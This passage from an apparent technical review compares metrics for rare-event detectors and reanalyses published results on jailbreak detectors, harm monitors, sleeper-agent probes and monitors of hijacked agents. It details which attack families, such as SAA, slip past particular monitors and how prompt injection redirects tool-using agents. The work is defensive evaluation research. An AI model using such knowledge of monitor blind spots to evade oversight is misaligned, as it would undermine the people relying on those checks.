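C's precision is 100% up to a recall of 20% and almost zero after that, so its AUPRC is about 0.20. D's precision is 90/1,090, or 8.3%, up to a recall of 90%, so its AUPRC is about 0.9 × 0.083, or 0.07. But an operator with a false-alarm budget of 0.1% would find 70 more events with D than with C, so AUPRC misranks the two detectors for that operator.

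C is the right choice for a team that can open fewer than about 240 alerts per million cases. If the choice depends instead on how bad each kind of error is, C is better only if a miss is less bad than about 14 false alarms, because D finds 70 more events for 1,000 more false alarms. Few people would rate a miss that low for a detector of serious crimes.

AUPRC undervalues D because it weights gains in precision by their absolute size. Raising precision from 0.01% to 8% adds less area than raising it from 90% to 100% over the same range of recall, but it cuts the number of alerts reviewers must check per detected event from 10,000 to about 12. Raising precision from 90% to 100% saves them one alert in ten.

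### The prevalence of the test set

Whether C or D has the higher AUPRC also depends on how common events are in the test set. In the next table, both ROC curves stay fixed and only the prevalence changes.

| Prevalence | AUPRC of C | AUPRC of D |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The order of C and D by AUPRC reverses at a prevalence of about 1 in 3,100. A change in prevalence can't reverse the order of two precisions at fixed operating points, but it can reverse the order by AUPRC because AUPRC averages precision over the whole curve, and D's precision falls much faster than C's as events become rarer. A developer choosing by AUPRC would pick D on a test set with 1% events but C on one with the real prevalence. D is the right choice for a budget of 0.1%, but the developer would pick it only because the test set had an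 unrealistic share of events.

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, propose a way to remove this dependence. One chooses a reference prevalence π₀ and calculates the precision that the detector would have there. If the test set has prevalence π, this means multiplying the number of false alarms by a constant w:

calibrated precision = hits / (hits + w × false alarms)

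w = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − π₀) / π₀].

Averaging the calibrated precision over the events gives the calibrated average precision. Restating results from a balanced test set for a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 means counting each false alarm 9,999 times. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same factor in computing F1.

Calibrated average precision allows fair comparisons between months or customer groups with different shares of events. It also lets a developer restate an old result for a new prevalence without collecting more data, as long as the TPRs and FPRs stay the same. But calibration doesn't make AUPRC suit the task. With a reference prevalence of 1 in 10,000, C would score higher than D on every test set, even for operators who should choose D.

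### The order of entries in RARE25

RARE25, the competition on early tumours in Barrett's oesophagus, shows how the choice of measure can affect how real detectors are judged. Jaspers and colleagues gave the teams 3,095 training images from two Dutch hospitals, of which 158 showed a tumour. The hidden test images came from 12 hospitals. The main measure was precision at 90% recall, calculated on resamples with 100 tumour-free images for each tumour image.

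On the full test set, which has about seven tumour-free images for each tumour image, the winning team IMSY had a precision of 32.0% at 90% recall. For a ratio of 100 to 1, the formula for calibrated precision gives 3.3%, close to the median of 3.5% in the resamples.

The winner depended on the measure. The table shows in what share of the resamples three of the teams came first.

| Team | Precision at 90% recall | AUROC | AUPRC |
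|---|---|---|---|
| IMSY | 60.0% | 60.4% | at most 0.4% |
| UT | 30.0% | 33.5% | 58.0% |
| MEDAI | at most 3.1% | at most 3.0% | 40.2% |

IMSY led UT by 17% on the main measure and by 0.3% on AUROC, but trailed it by 9% on AUPRC. A hospital choosing by AUPRC would probably have bought UT's detector, or perhaps MEDAI's, and had more false alarms at the recall it needed.

AUROC agreed with the main measure even though tumours were rare. At a precision of 3.5% and a recall of 90%, IMSY's detector flags about a quarter of all tumour-free images. That false-positive rate is well within the range that mostly determines AUROC, whereas AUPRC at this prevalence depends mostly on the highest-scoring images. This fits McDermott and colleagues' advice to use AUROC when misses are very harmful.

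Another entry, from the team SAINTS, had a precision of 78% at a recall of 66% on the team's own validation images, but only 9% at a recall of 90%. A detector can rank the obvious tumours very well and still produce many false alarms when it is set to find the subtle ones.

RARE25 is only one competition, and IMSY's first place was far from certain. IMSY also trained half of its 40 networks with a loss function designed to improve precision at 90% recall, which may explain part of its lead on that measure. Jaspers and colleagues recommend that researchers report precision at the recall the clinic requires, with its uncertainty.

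### The Matthews correlation and F2

Some researchers would rather replace AUROC with scores computed at one threshold. Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2025), in *Why ROC-AUC Alone Is Insufficient for Highly Imbalanced Data*, recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and F2 as the main measures, with AUPRC and the H-measure as companions. The MCC is the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the true classes. When events are rare, it is close to the square root of precision times recall. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

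F2 = 5 × hits / (5 × hits + 4 × misses + false alarms).

Imani and colleagues tested four kinds of classifier on three datasets. They trained each classifier on the original data and again with each of four oversampling methods, which add artificial events to the training data. In their most striking example, on card fraud, an oversampling method called ADASYN caused logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to produce thousands of false alarms. The table also includes a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

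| | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with ADASYN | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds found (of 148) | 92 | 132 | 113 |
| False alarms | 15 | 6,595 | 5 |
| AUROC | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| AUPRC | 0.708 | 0.711 | 0.821 |
| MCC | 0.731 | 0.126 | 0.855 |
| F2 | 0.658 | 0.090 | 0.796 |

Imani and colleagues criticize AUROC because it rose while false alarms multiplied. But AUPRC rose slightly too, which suggests that ADASYN hardly changed how well the classifier ranked transactions. It mainly raised the scores, so many more transactions passed the threshold. On a dataset of yeast proteins, ADASYN increased logistic regression's false alarms from 1 to 142 while AUPRC stayed at 0.679. A stricter threshold would probably remove most of the added false alarms. The low MCC and F2 are useful warnings to someone who can't change the threshold, but they are weak evidence that the detector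 itself is worse.

The random forest is stronger evidence against AUROC. It found 21 more frauds than plain logistic regression and raised a third as many false alarms, yet its AUROC was lower. For a bank that can accept at most 15 false alarms in this test set of 85,000 transactions, AUROC misranked the two classifiers, while AUPRC, the MCC and F2 ranked them correctly.

Imani and colleagues also say that the MCC and F2 reflect the costs of deployment better, but their datasets don't include any costs. Part of their evidence is that the two measures rank the classifiers similarly, which is unsurprising because both are calculated from the same hits and false alarms at the same threshold. F2 rises if each extra hit brings fewer than 5/F2 − 1 extra false alarms, or about seven for plain logistic regression. ADASYN caught more frauds, but with about 165 extra false alarms for each one. Whether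 that is too many depends on what a missed fraud costs the bank.

Two of the paper's theoretical arguments are mistaken. Davis and Goadrich did not prove that AUPRC is strictly more informative than AUROC when events are rare, though the paper says they did. The paper is also wrong that comparisons between pairs of harmless cases overwhelm AUROC, because AUROC compares each event only with harmless cases. In a journal version of the study, *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026) repeat the call to stop relying on AUROC alone.

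The MCC and F2 can also rank detectors differently. At the best threshold for each measure, detector C has a higher MCC than detector D (0.45 against 0.27) but a lower F2 score (0.24 against 0.30). A developer who followed the recommendation to report both would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for detecting one more event.

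## Measured disagreements among safety classifiers

Most of the reversals so far came from invented detectors, card fraud or particle physics. Researchers have published both an aggregate score and the TPR at a strict FPR for several safety classifiers. In some of these results, the aggregate score only makes the detectors look better than they are, while in others it reverses their order. Accuracy often reverses the order. AUROC does so in a sizeable minority of comparisons at an FPR of 1%, and less often at 5%.

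### High AUROCs and missed detections

An early appeal for stricter reporting was posted on an internet forum for AI alignment research, in response to an Anthropic blog post about sleeper agents. These are language models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. The blog post described probes that detect this misbehavior from a model's internal activations, with AUROCs between about 97% and 99%. The forum poster, who had worked on differential privacy, a mathematical approach to protecting personal data, asked anyone who presents a detector of misalignment to report its TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. Someone replied with the figures for the blog post's main plot.

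| FPR | False alerts per million harmless cases | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 89% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 97% |

These figures cannot show misranking because they don't compare two detectors. If the scores were normal with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.99 would give TPRs of 58%, 83% and 95% at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The probe's TPR was higher than that at 1% and 5% but much lower at 0.1%, so even someone who knew its TPR at 1% could easily have overestimated it at 0.1%.

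Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found a similar pattern in 12 small language models. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and updates. Llorente-Saguer used three methods to find a direction in it that separates harmful from harmless requests, fitting them on 100 requests of each kind and testing them on 670 harmful and 750 harmless requests. The first method took the difference between the two groups' average activations, the second searched for the direction that maximised a smooth approximation of AUROC, and the third scored the angle between a request's activations and a fitted direction. The table gives each method's average over the 12 models and the results of four existing safety classifiers on the same requests.

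| Detector | AUROC | TPR at FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Probe, approximate AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Probe, difference of averages | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Probe, angle | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

AUROC and TPR rank the seven detectors in the same order, so a developer who chose by AUROC would have chosen correctly. But the AUROCs span only 6 percentage points, while the TPRs span 69. The gap between the two best probe methods is 13 times as large in TPR as in AUROC.

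The same method can give very different results on different language models. Among probes with an AUROC above 0.96, the difference-of-averages method had a TPR of 53.0% on a version of Qwen2.5 and 86.9% on a version of Llama-3.2. The AUROCs were in the same order (0.961 and 0.989), so the aggregate score again made the weaker probe look better than its TPR did, but didn't misrank it. There were a few small reversals. On two of the 12 models, the angle method had the highest AUROC of the three methods by 0.001 but the lowest TPR. These differences are well within the sampling error.

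ShieldGemma's low TPR comes mainly from hard negatives. A third of the harmless requests were from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that resemble harmful ones. Against the other harmless requests, all ordinary instructions, ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.99 and a TPR of 80% to 95%, depending on the source of the harmful requests. Against XSTest, its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.86 and its TPR was 15% to 31%. The average AUROC was still a respectable 0.939.

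AUROC can also understate how badly a detector has deteriorated. Llorente-Saguer fitted a probe on the base version of Gemma-3 and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. Its AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a probe fitted on the instruction-tuned version, but its TPR was 17.5%, compared with 75.1%. An operator who checked only AUROC after a model update might have decided that the old probe still worked well enough.

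### Classifiers that reason before they answer

*Reasoning's Razor*, the study of classifiers that reason before answering, contains clearer reversals. One task was to recognise unsafe prompts and replies in nine datasets. The other was to recognise hallucinations, meaning answers that the supplied documents don't support, in six datasets. The models included general ones such as Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, and models fine-tuned for one of the tasks. Each model classified the same texts with and without reasoning. Its score for each text was the probability it gave to the label "unsafe" or, for hallucinations, "fail".

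The fine-tuned safety classifier, a version of Llama-3-8B, gave these average results:

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| TPR at FPR 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| TPR at FPR 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| TPR at FPR 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |

Accuracy misranks the two versions at all three limits, but AUROC does not. Accuracy depends on the default threshold of 0.5, at which the version with reasoning flagged 15.3% of the harmless texts. A service that could tolerate that many false alarms might reasonably prefer the version with reasoning.

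In hallucination detection, AUROC often gives the wrong order too.

| Model | AUROC with reasoning | AUROC without | TPR at FPR 1% with reasoning | TPR at FPR 1% without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B | 0.876 | 0.843 | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.906 | 0.889 | 32.6% | 51.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.921 | 0.889 | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.917 | 0.888 | 35.0% | 51.3% |

In the detailed results of *Reasoning's Razor*, every model found more events without reasoning than with it when the false positive rate was 1%. The last two columns show how often an aggregate score favoured reasoning even so.

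| Task | Models | Accuracy favours reasoning | AUROC favours reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Hallucinations | 10 | 9 | 7 |

Accuracy therefore gave the wrong order for 16 of the 19 models, and AUROC did so for 9. Three of the nine AUROC cases are unconvincing. In the two cases of unsafe text, the AUROCs differ by 0.003 or less. In one of the hallucination cases, Lynx-70B has exactly the same AUROCs and TPRs as Lynx-8B on one set of examples, which is probably a copying error, and its overall lead in AUROC is under 0.005. The other six cases have AUROC leads of 0.017 to 0.033.

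Raising the FPR limit removes many of the reversals. For Lynx-8B, the two versions are almost level at an FPR of 3%, and the version with reasoning leads 60.5% to 59.0% at 5%. At the 5% limit, AUROC gives the wrong order for only 4 of the 19 models.

According to *Reasoning's Razor*, this happens because reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1, even when the answer is wrong. In one example, a model's estimate of the probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. When many harmless texts score this close to 1, a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes most of the unsafe ones. Reasoning can therefore raise accuracy by correcting many errors in the middle of the range, while adding a few very confident errors that sharply reduce the TPR at 1%.

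Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B found 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without it, at a false positive rate of 1%. The model made few false alarms there even at its default threshold. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the share it found to 79.2%.

In a related experiment, QwQ-32B stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. These scores ranked the texts in much the same order as the label probabilities did, with a rank correlation of 0.86 without reasoning. Yet at an FPR of 1%, the TPR was 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with label probabilities, and with stated confidence it was zero on several sets. Models tend to repeat the same few numbers. If more than 1% of harmless texts receive the highest number the model uses, a threshold can meet the 1% limit only by flagging no texts.

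The averages probably overstate how well a single classifier could perform in deployment. They appear to be based on a separate threshold for each set of examples, whereas an operator would usually need one threshold for all traffic. This problem applies equally to the versions with and without reasoning, so it casts less doubt on the reversals than on the TPRs.

### Jailbreak detectors on four language models

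Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, compare detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a language model to do what it would normally refuse. They tested four detectors that look inside the model:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts, and follows how the comparison changes from layer to layer.
- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe examples.
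- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the hidden states.
- The linear probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer.

The fifth detector, a baseline, uses only the text and measures perplexity, or how improbable the words are according to a language model. Tehabsim and colleagues ran all five detectors on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, with prompts from twelve families of attack. They set each threshold so that a chosen share of about 1,000 harmless prompts from real users would exceed it, then counted false alarms on another 500. The next table compares MTK and the linear probe, averaged over the twelve families.

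| Language model | Detector | AUROC | TPR at nominal FPR 1% | TPR at nominal FPR 5% | False alarms at nominal 1% (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% | 3 |
| Llama-3 | Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% | 2 |
| Mistral | MTK | 0.943 | 16.0% | 60.8% | 3 |
| Mistral | Linear probe | 0.881 | 28.6% | 50.6% | 4 |
| Llama-2 | MTK | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% | 7 |
| Llama-2 | Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% | 6 |
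| Vicuna | MTK | 0.912 | 36.9% | 55.4% | 10 |
| Vicuna | Linear probe | 0.889 | 18.8% | 40.3% | 6 |

On Llama-3 and Mistral, MTK has a higher AUROC than the probe but catches far fewer attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The probe leads on both measures on Llama-2, and MTK leads on both on Vicuna. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector with the higher AUROC also catches more attacks on all four models. The choice of detector on Llama-3 therefore depends on whether the operator can accept false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts or only 1%.

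The five detectors form ten pairs on each of the four language models, or 40 in total. At a nominal FPR of 1%, the detector with the higher AUROC has the lower TPR in 10 of the 40 pairs. At 5%, this happens in four. The detector with the highest AUROC also has the highest TPR on one of the four language models at 1%, and on three at 5%.

These counts need caution because a target FPR of 1% allows only five false alarms among the 500 harmless prompts, so a few unusual prompts can change the result. The actual number of false alarms also differed between detectors. On Vicuna, HiddenDetect has the highest AUROC but catches fewer attacks than MTK at the 1% target (26.8% against 36.9%). However, MTK raised ten false alarms and HiddenDetect raised three, so the order might change at equal FPRs. On Llama-3, the probe had slightly fewer false alarms than MTK, so unequal FPRs don't explain the probe's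 lead.

Tehabsim and colleagues also warn that their results are not a ranking of detectors. They adapted HiddenDetect for the comparison and had to port GradSafe to three of the language models. This matters less for MTK, whose published code they ran, and for the probe, which they built. However, MTK depends on a random seed. Of about 50 seeds, the one configured for each language model had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. With a more typical seed, MTK's lead in AUROC would probably have been smaller.

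The oddest reversal was between the perplexity baseline and MTK on Llama-2. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.574, not much better than chance, while MTK had 0.935. Yet at a nominal FPR of 1%, perplexity caught 17.1% of attacks with three false alarms, while MTK caught 12.5% with seven. At that threshold, perplexity caught every prompt from a family called SAA, of which MTK caught none, and these prompts account for almost half of perplexity's average TPR.

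The choice of threshold can also make results look better than they are. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on curated harmless instructions rather than real prompts, aiming for a 5% false positive rate, it flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended share. On Llama-3, it caught 93.3% of attacks at this looser threshold, but 74.2% after they reset the threshold on real prompts.

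### Averaging over attack families

Averaging AUROC over attack families can create a reversal or hide one. Each family's AUROC uses the same harmless prompts, so the average equals the AUROC for a hypothetical mix of attacks in which every family is equally common. Tehabsim and colleagues had 500 prompts from some families and only 19 from one, but each family counts for a twelfth of the average. Three of the twelve are versions of PAP that differ in which language model wrote the prompts, so PAP counts for a quarter.

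MTK leads in AUROC on Llama-3 only because of SAA, where its AUROC was 0.918 and the probe's was 0.586. Over the other eleven families, the probe would average 0.970 and MTK 0.966, so AUROC would rank the two in the same order as TPR at 1%. MTK's higher AUROC on SAA had almost no practical benefit. At a nominal FPR of 5%, MTK caught 0.2% of the SAA prompts and the probe caught none. On Mistral, the two metrics would give opposite rankings even without SAA, with MTK ahead in AUROC by 0.940 to 0.873 and behind in TPR at 1% by 17% to 31%.

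The next table gives some of MTK's results for single families at a nominal FPR of 5%.

| Language model | Attack family | AUROC | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3 | PAP (written by Llama-2) | 0.922 | 40.5% |
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama-2 | PAIR | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Mistral | JailJudge | 0.918 | 55.0% |

For SAA on Llama-3, the AUROC was 0.918, but the TPR was 0.2% at the threshold's actual FPR of 3.2%. If the SAA scores had been normal with the same variance as those of harmless prompts, that AUROC would have meant a TPR of about 55% at the same FPR. The TPR can be this low because the SAA prompts' scores are close together, above those of most harmless prompts but just below the threshold.

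On Llama-2, raising MTK's FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% raises its TPR for SAA from 11.4% to 100%, with only 11 more false alarms among the 500 harmless prompts. The rough location of this jump can be estimated from the AUROC. If all events had the same score, the detector would catch none of them until its FPR reached 1 − AUROC, and then all of them. For SAA on Llama-2, 1 − AUROC is 5.8%. By the same reasoning, an operator would need an FPR of around 8% to catch SAA on Llama-3.

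The original SAA prompts all made the same underlying request, which could have explained the similar scores. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a version with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 0.7% of these on Llama-3, but it caught 97% when the researchers removed one component of the attack.

A low TPR can also mean that the detector ranks the attacks badly. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama-3, so it usually gave harmless prompts higher scores than attacks. A looser threshold would help MTK with this family but would do little for HiddenDetect. AUROC helps tell these two problems apart, but it doesn't show whether a detector is good enough to use.

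In 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a language model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20% at a nominal FPR of 5%. Excluding SAA reduces the count to nine, and in eight of those the family was one called Zulu.

How well the average measures performance on the task depends on who sends the attacks. It is a reasonable measure if users try whatever jailbreaks are circulating, and would be better if its weights matched how often each family appears. If an attacker can test several families and keep the one that works, the average is a poor measure because the lowest TPR on any family matters most. By that standard, MTK and the probe are both nearly useless on Llama-3, whichever has the better average.

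Average scores also don't show which detectors would work well together. On Llama-3 at a nominal FPR of 1%, the probe catches no SAA prompts, while perplexity catches all of them. Flagging every prompt that either detector flags would raise the average TPR from 41.6% to at least 49.9%, with an FPR of at most 1.4%. Perplexity's average AUROC of 0.595 would not suggest this pairing.

A developer can move detection from one family to another without changing the average much. MTK's malicious examples included 600 from one dataset, and in one experiment Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of them with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, the TPR for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100% while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%, so the average over all twelve rose by only three points. On Mistral, the same change lowered the TPR for SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average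 for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

All of these TPRs count attack prompts, and many attacks fail even when no detector stops them. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that passed an automatic test for harmful content and found that only three contained harmful content somebody could act on. A detector that catches fewer prompts could therefore prevent more harm, if it catches the ones that work.

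### Monitors and a model's own refusals

Language models already refuse many harmful requests, so an operator may want to know whether a monitor catches more than the refusals do. AUROC doesn't measure this, because its calculation doesn't include the model's refusals. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, treat refusal as a detector with a single operating point. They count how many harmless prompts the model refuses, set the monitor's threshold so that it flags the same number of them, and compare how many harmful prompts each catches.

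Researchers tested 15 language models and 38 monitors that read activations, using harmful and harmless requests that had been reworded or disguised. Some monitors read the activations at the end of the user's request, and others just before the model begins its reply. At equal numbers of false alarms, those that read just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%. Monitors that read at the end of the request performed poorly when the wording changed. Latent Guard was originally one of these, and it ranked harm less well than a simple word-count classifier in every language model. On the undisguised requests that Llorente-Saguer used, Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.959.

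The lead of 44% to 32% is less impressive than it looks. Let r be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, a the share of those that the monitor also flags, and b the share of the remaining harmful prompts that it flags. The monitor's lead is then

(1 − r) · b − r · (1 − a).

All of the monitor's gain over the model's refusals comes from prompts that count as answered. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, the model refuses 320 and the monitor flags 440, so at least 120 of the flagged prompts were answered. If the monitor misses 80 of the refused prompts, it must flag 200 of the answered ones to reach 440.

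Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. They therefore counted some prompts as "answered" even though the model hedged, left out the harmful part or refused in words not on the list. Flagging these prompts raises the monitor's true positive rate but prevents little harm.

Across all 38 monitors, those with larger gains over the model's refusals also followed those refusals more closely. To measure this, Mishra and colleagues compared pairs of language models on prompts that one refused and the other answered. For each model, they calculated its monitor's AUROC on these prompts, with the model's refusals as the events. They then added the two AUROCs and subtracted 1. The result is zero if the two monitors give the same scores. It is 0.45 to 0.49 when the score is the probability that the model's reply begins with a refusal.

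An operator who adds a monitor will normally keep the refusals as well. Flagging a prompt the model would have refused anyway then adds nothing, so the monitor's value depends on b and on how many extra false alarms it raises. A monitor that closely follows the model's refusals is likely to miss the requests that the model readily answers, even if it has the higher TPR at a matched FPR. That TPR is the right measure for choosing between the two detectors, but an operator deciding whether to run both needs the TPR on the harmful prompts that the model answers.

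## From a test set to live traffic

A developer can choose a sensible task measure, such as the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, and still pick the worse detector because live traffic differs from the test set. Events may be rarer or of different kinds, harmless cases may be harder to classify, and opponents may change their behaviour once they face the detector. The error comes from the change in population rather than from the measure, so it isn't misranking in the strict sense, and a better measure won't prevent it.

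### When a different mix reverses the order

Suppose harmless traffic consists of several kinds of case, such as small talk, programming questions and chemistry homework, and let hⱼ be the share of kind j. Let eₖ be the share of events that are of kind k. At a fixed threshold,

FPR = Σ hⱼ · FPRⱼ

TPR = Σ eₖ · TPRₖ.

The rates for each kind depend on the detector, but the shares depend on what the builders of the test set collected. If detector A has a lower FPR than B on every kind of harmless case and a higher TPR on every kind of event, A stays ahead at these thresholds for any mix of the same kinds. If each detector leads on some kinds, the order depends on the mix. The same is true of AUROC, because it is the average of the AUROCs for every pairing of a kind of event with a kind of harmless case, weighted by hⱼ · eₖ.

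Prevalence appears in none of these formulas, so it matters only for measures that include it, such as F1 and AUPRC.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that detectors ranked differently on different test sets. They trained detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions, and tested them on held-out prompts from the same sources and on three other sets. They scored the detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless prompts. On the held-out prompts, a simple model based on word frequencies scored 0.60, and one based on sentence meaning scored 0.83. On a set whose harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks, the word-frequency model scored highest of all the detectors, at about 0.81.

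The threshold probably explains part of this. On the held-out prompts, the two models' AUROCs were 0.896 and 0.933, much closer than their macro-F1 scores, so the word-frequency model may have ranked prompts fairly well but used a poor threshold. On the set with hard negatives, at an FPR of 5%, a neural network called DeBERTa had a higher average TPR than the word-frequency model (60.0% against 54.5%). But DeBERTa's TPR had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points over three training runs, so this ranking is very uncertain.

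### Detectors of hijacked agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail client or a payment service. An attacker who controls some of the text the agent reads can sometimes redirect it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that look for signs of this in an agent's trace, the record of its tool calls.

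An initial audit of eleven published evaluations found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases in test sets that contained both classes. None of the evaluations varied that share, six used only one benchmark, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector.

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic traces. The test set had 831 attacked traces and 825 harmless ones, including 225 hard negatives. They set most thresholds to flag 80% of the attacked traces in the training data and calculated what precision would be if 2% of sessions were attacked. The monitor in the next table is AlignmentCheck, a published prompt used here with the language model Llama 3.3 to check whether each action serves the user's request.

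| Detector | Information used | AUROC | AUPRC at 2% attacks | TPR | FPR | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR-B | Ten features of behaviour, such as the number of calls | 0.830 | 0.152 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| LR-C | The same features and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 0.232 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GRU | The same features and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.382 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
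| TF-IDF | Words in the full text | 0.999 | 0.984 | 76.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Monitor | The user's request and the agent's actions | 0.856 | 0.089 | 76.9% | 17.3% | 8.3% |

LR-C's AUROC of 0.879 makes it look better than it is. Out of 1,000 sessions, it would flag 203, of which only about 15 would be real attacks. But AUROC ranks LR-B, LR-C, the GRU and TF-IDF in the same order as precision does, so a team choosing among these four by AUROC would have picked the most precise one.

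Hard negatives also lower LR-C's precision without changing its ranking. LR-C flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless traces and 38.7% of hard negatives, so at a 2% attack rate its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. This drop could still mislead someone who compares results from different test sets. LR-C's 3.9% on hard negatives is lower than LR-B's 5.4% on the full mix, even though LR-C has the higher precision when both are tested on the same traces.

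The table also shows that AUROC and AUPRC can rank two detectors differently on a single population. The monitor has a higher AUROC than LR-B, but LR-B has a higher AUPRC at a 2% attack rate, and the 95% intervals for AUPRC don't overlap. At the thresholds in the table, the monitor is better because it finds almost as many attacks with far fewer false alarms. AUPRC therefore misranks the two detectors for an operator who needs to find about three quarters of the attacks. LR-B may be better for someone who can open only the few highest-scoring alerts.

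### New tools and new benchmarks

The clearest reversals involved tools the detectors had not seen in training. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the test traces and measured coverage, the share of tool calls for which the detector still recognised the tool.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | FPR, all tools known | FPR, no tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
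| LR-B | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| LR-C | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| GRU | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The order of the three detectors reverses as fewer calls use known tools. LR-C fell about level with LR-B (0.825 against 0.830) at a coverage of 48%, meaning that about half of the calls used known tools. The GRU and LR-C changed places somewhere between coverages of 78% and 48%. A company whose agents use mostly new tools would therefore choose the worst of the three if it relied on a test set containing only known tools.

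The reason is easiest to see in LR-C, which adds up evidence from two sources:

score = (evidence from tools) + (evidence from behaviour) + constant.

When every tool is unknown, all the tool counts are zero, so the first term is the same for every trace and the ranking depends only on the evidence from behaviour. LR-C learned its weights for that evidence alongside the tool counts, and without the counts they work less well than LR-B's. The first term also raises every score, which explains the false alarms. In tests that left out all the tools of one domain, such as email or banking, it multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by about five to seven.

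The GRU represents unknown tools by a special token that never occurred in its training data, so it never learned how to interpret that token. Abbasi and colleagues trained another version in which the token randomly replaced 20% of the tools. With no tools known, this version's AUROC was 0.794 and its FPR stayed between 5% and 7%. They conclude that this training removes the GRU's reversal. That is true relative to LR-C but not LR-B, whose AUROC is 0.830 whether all or none of the tools are known. The new version is above LR-B when all tools are known, with an AUROC of 0.943, but below it when none are. Its AUROC was also lower than LR-B's in each of the five domains when the training data left that domain out.

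These tests are extreme because the domains in AgentDrift have no tools in common. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of several commercial language models, a similar test did not consistently reproduce the reversal between LR-C and LR-B. The results show that new tools can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens in practice.

Changing the benchmark had an even larger effect. TF-IDF, almost perfect on AgentDrift, had an AUROC of 0.520 on AgentDojo, which is close to chance. The monitor, which needed no training on either benchmark, had 0.930. Anyone who used AgentDrift to choose between the two would have picked the worse one for AgentDojo. TF-IDF had apparently learned patterns that came from how AgentDrift's traces were generated. For example, the text "2026" occurred in 74% of the ordinary harmless training traces but only 5% of the attacked ones.

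The monitor's results depend on which language model runs it. The next table gives the monitor's precision at a 2% attack rate under its published decision rule, which flags a trace if the model flags any step.

| Language model | AgentDrift | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 7.3% | 9.6% |
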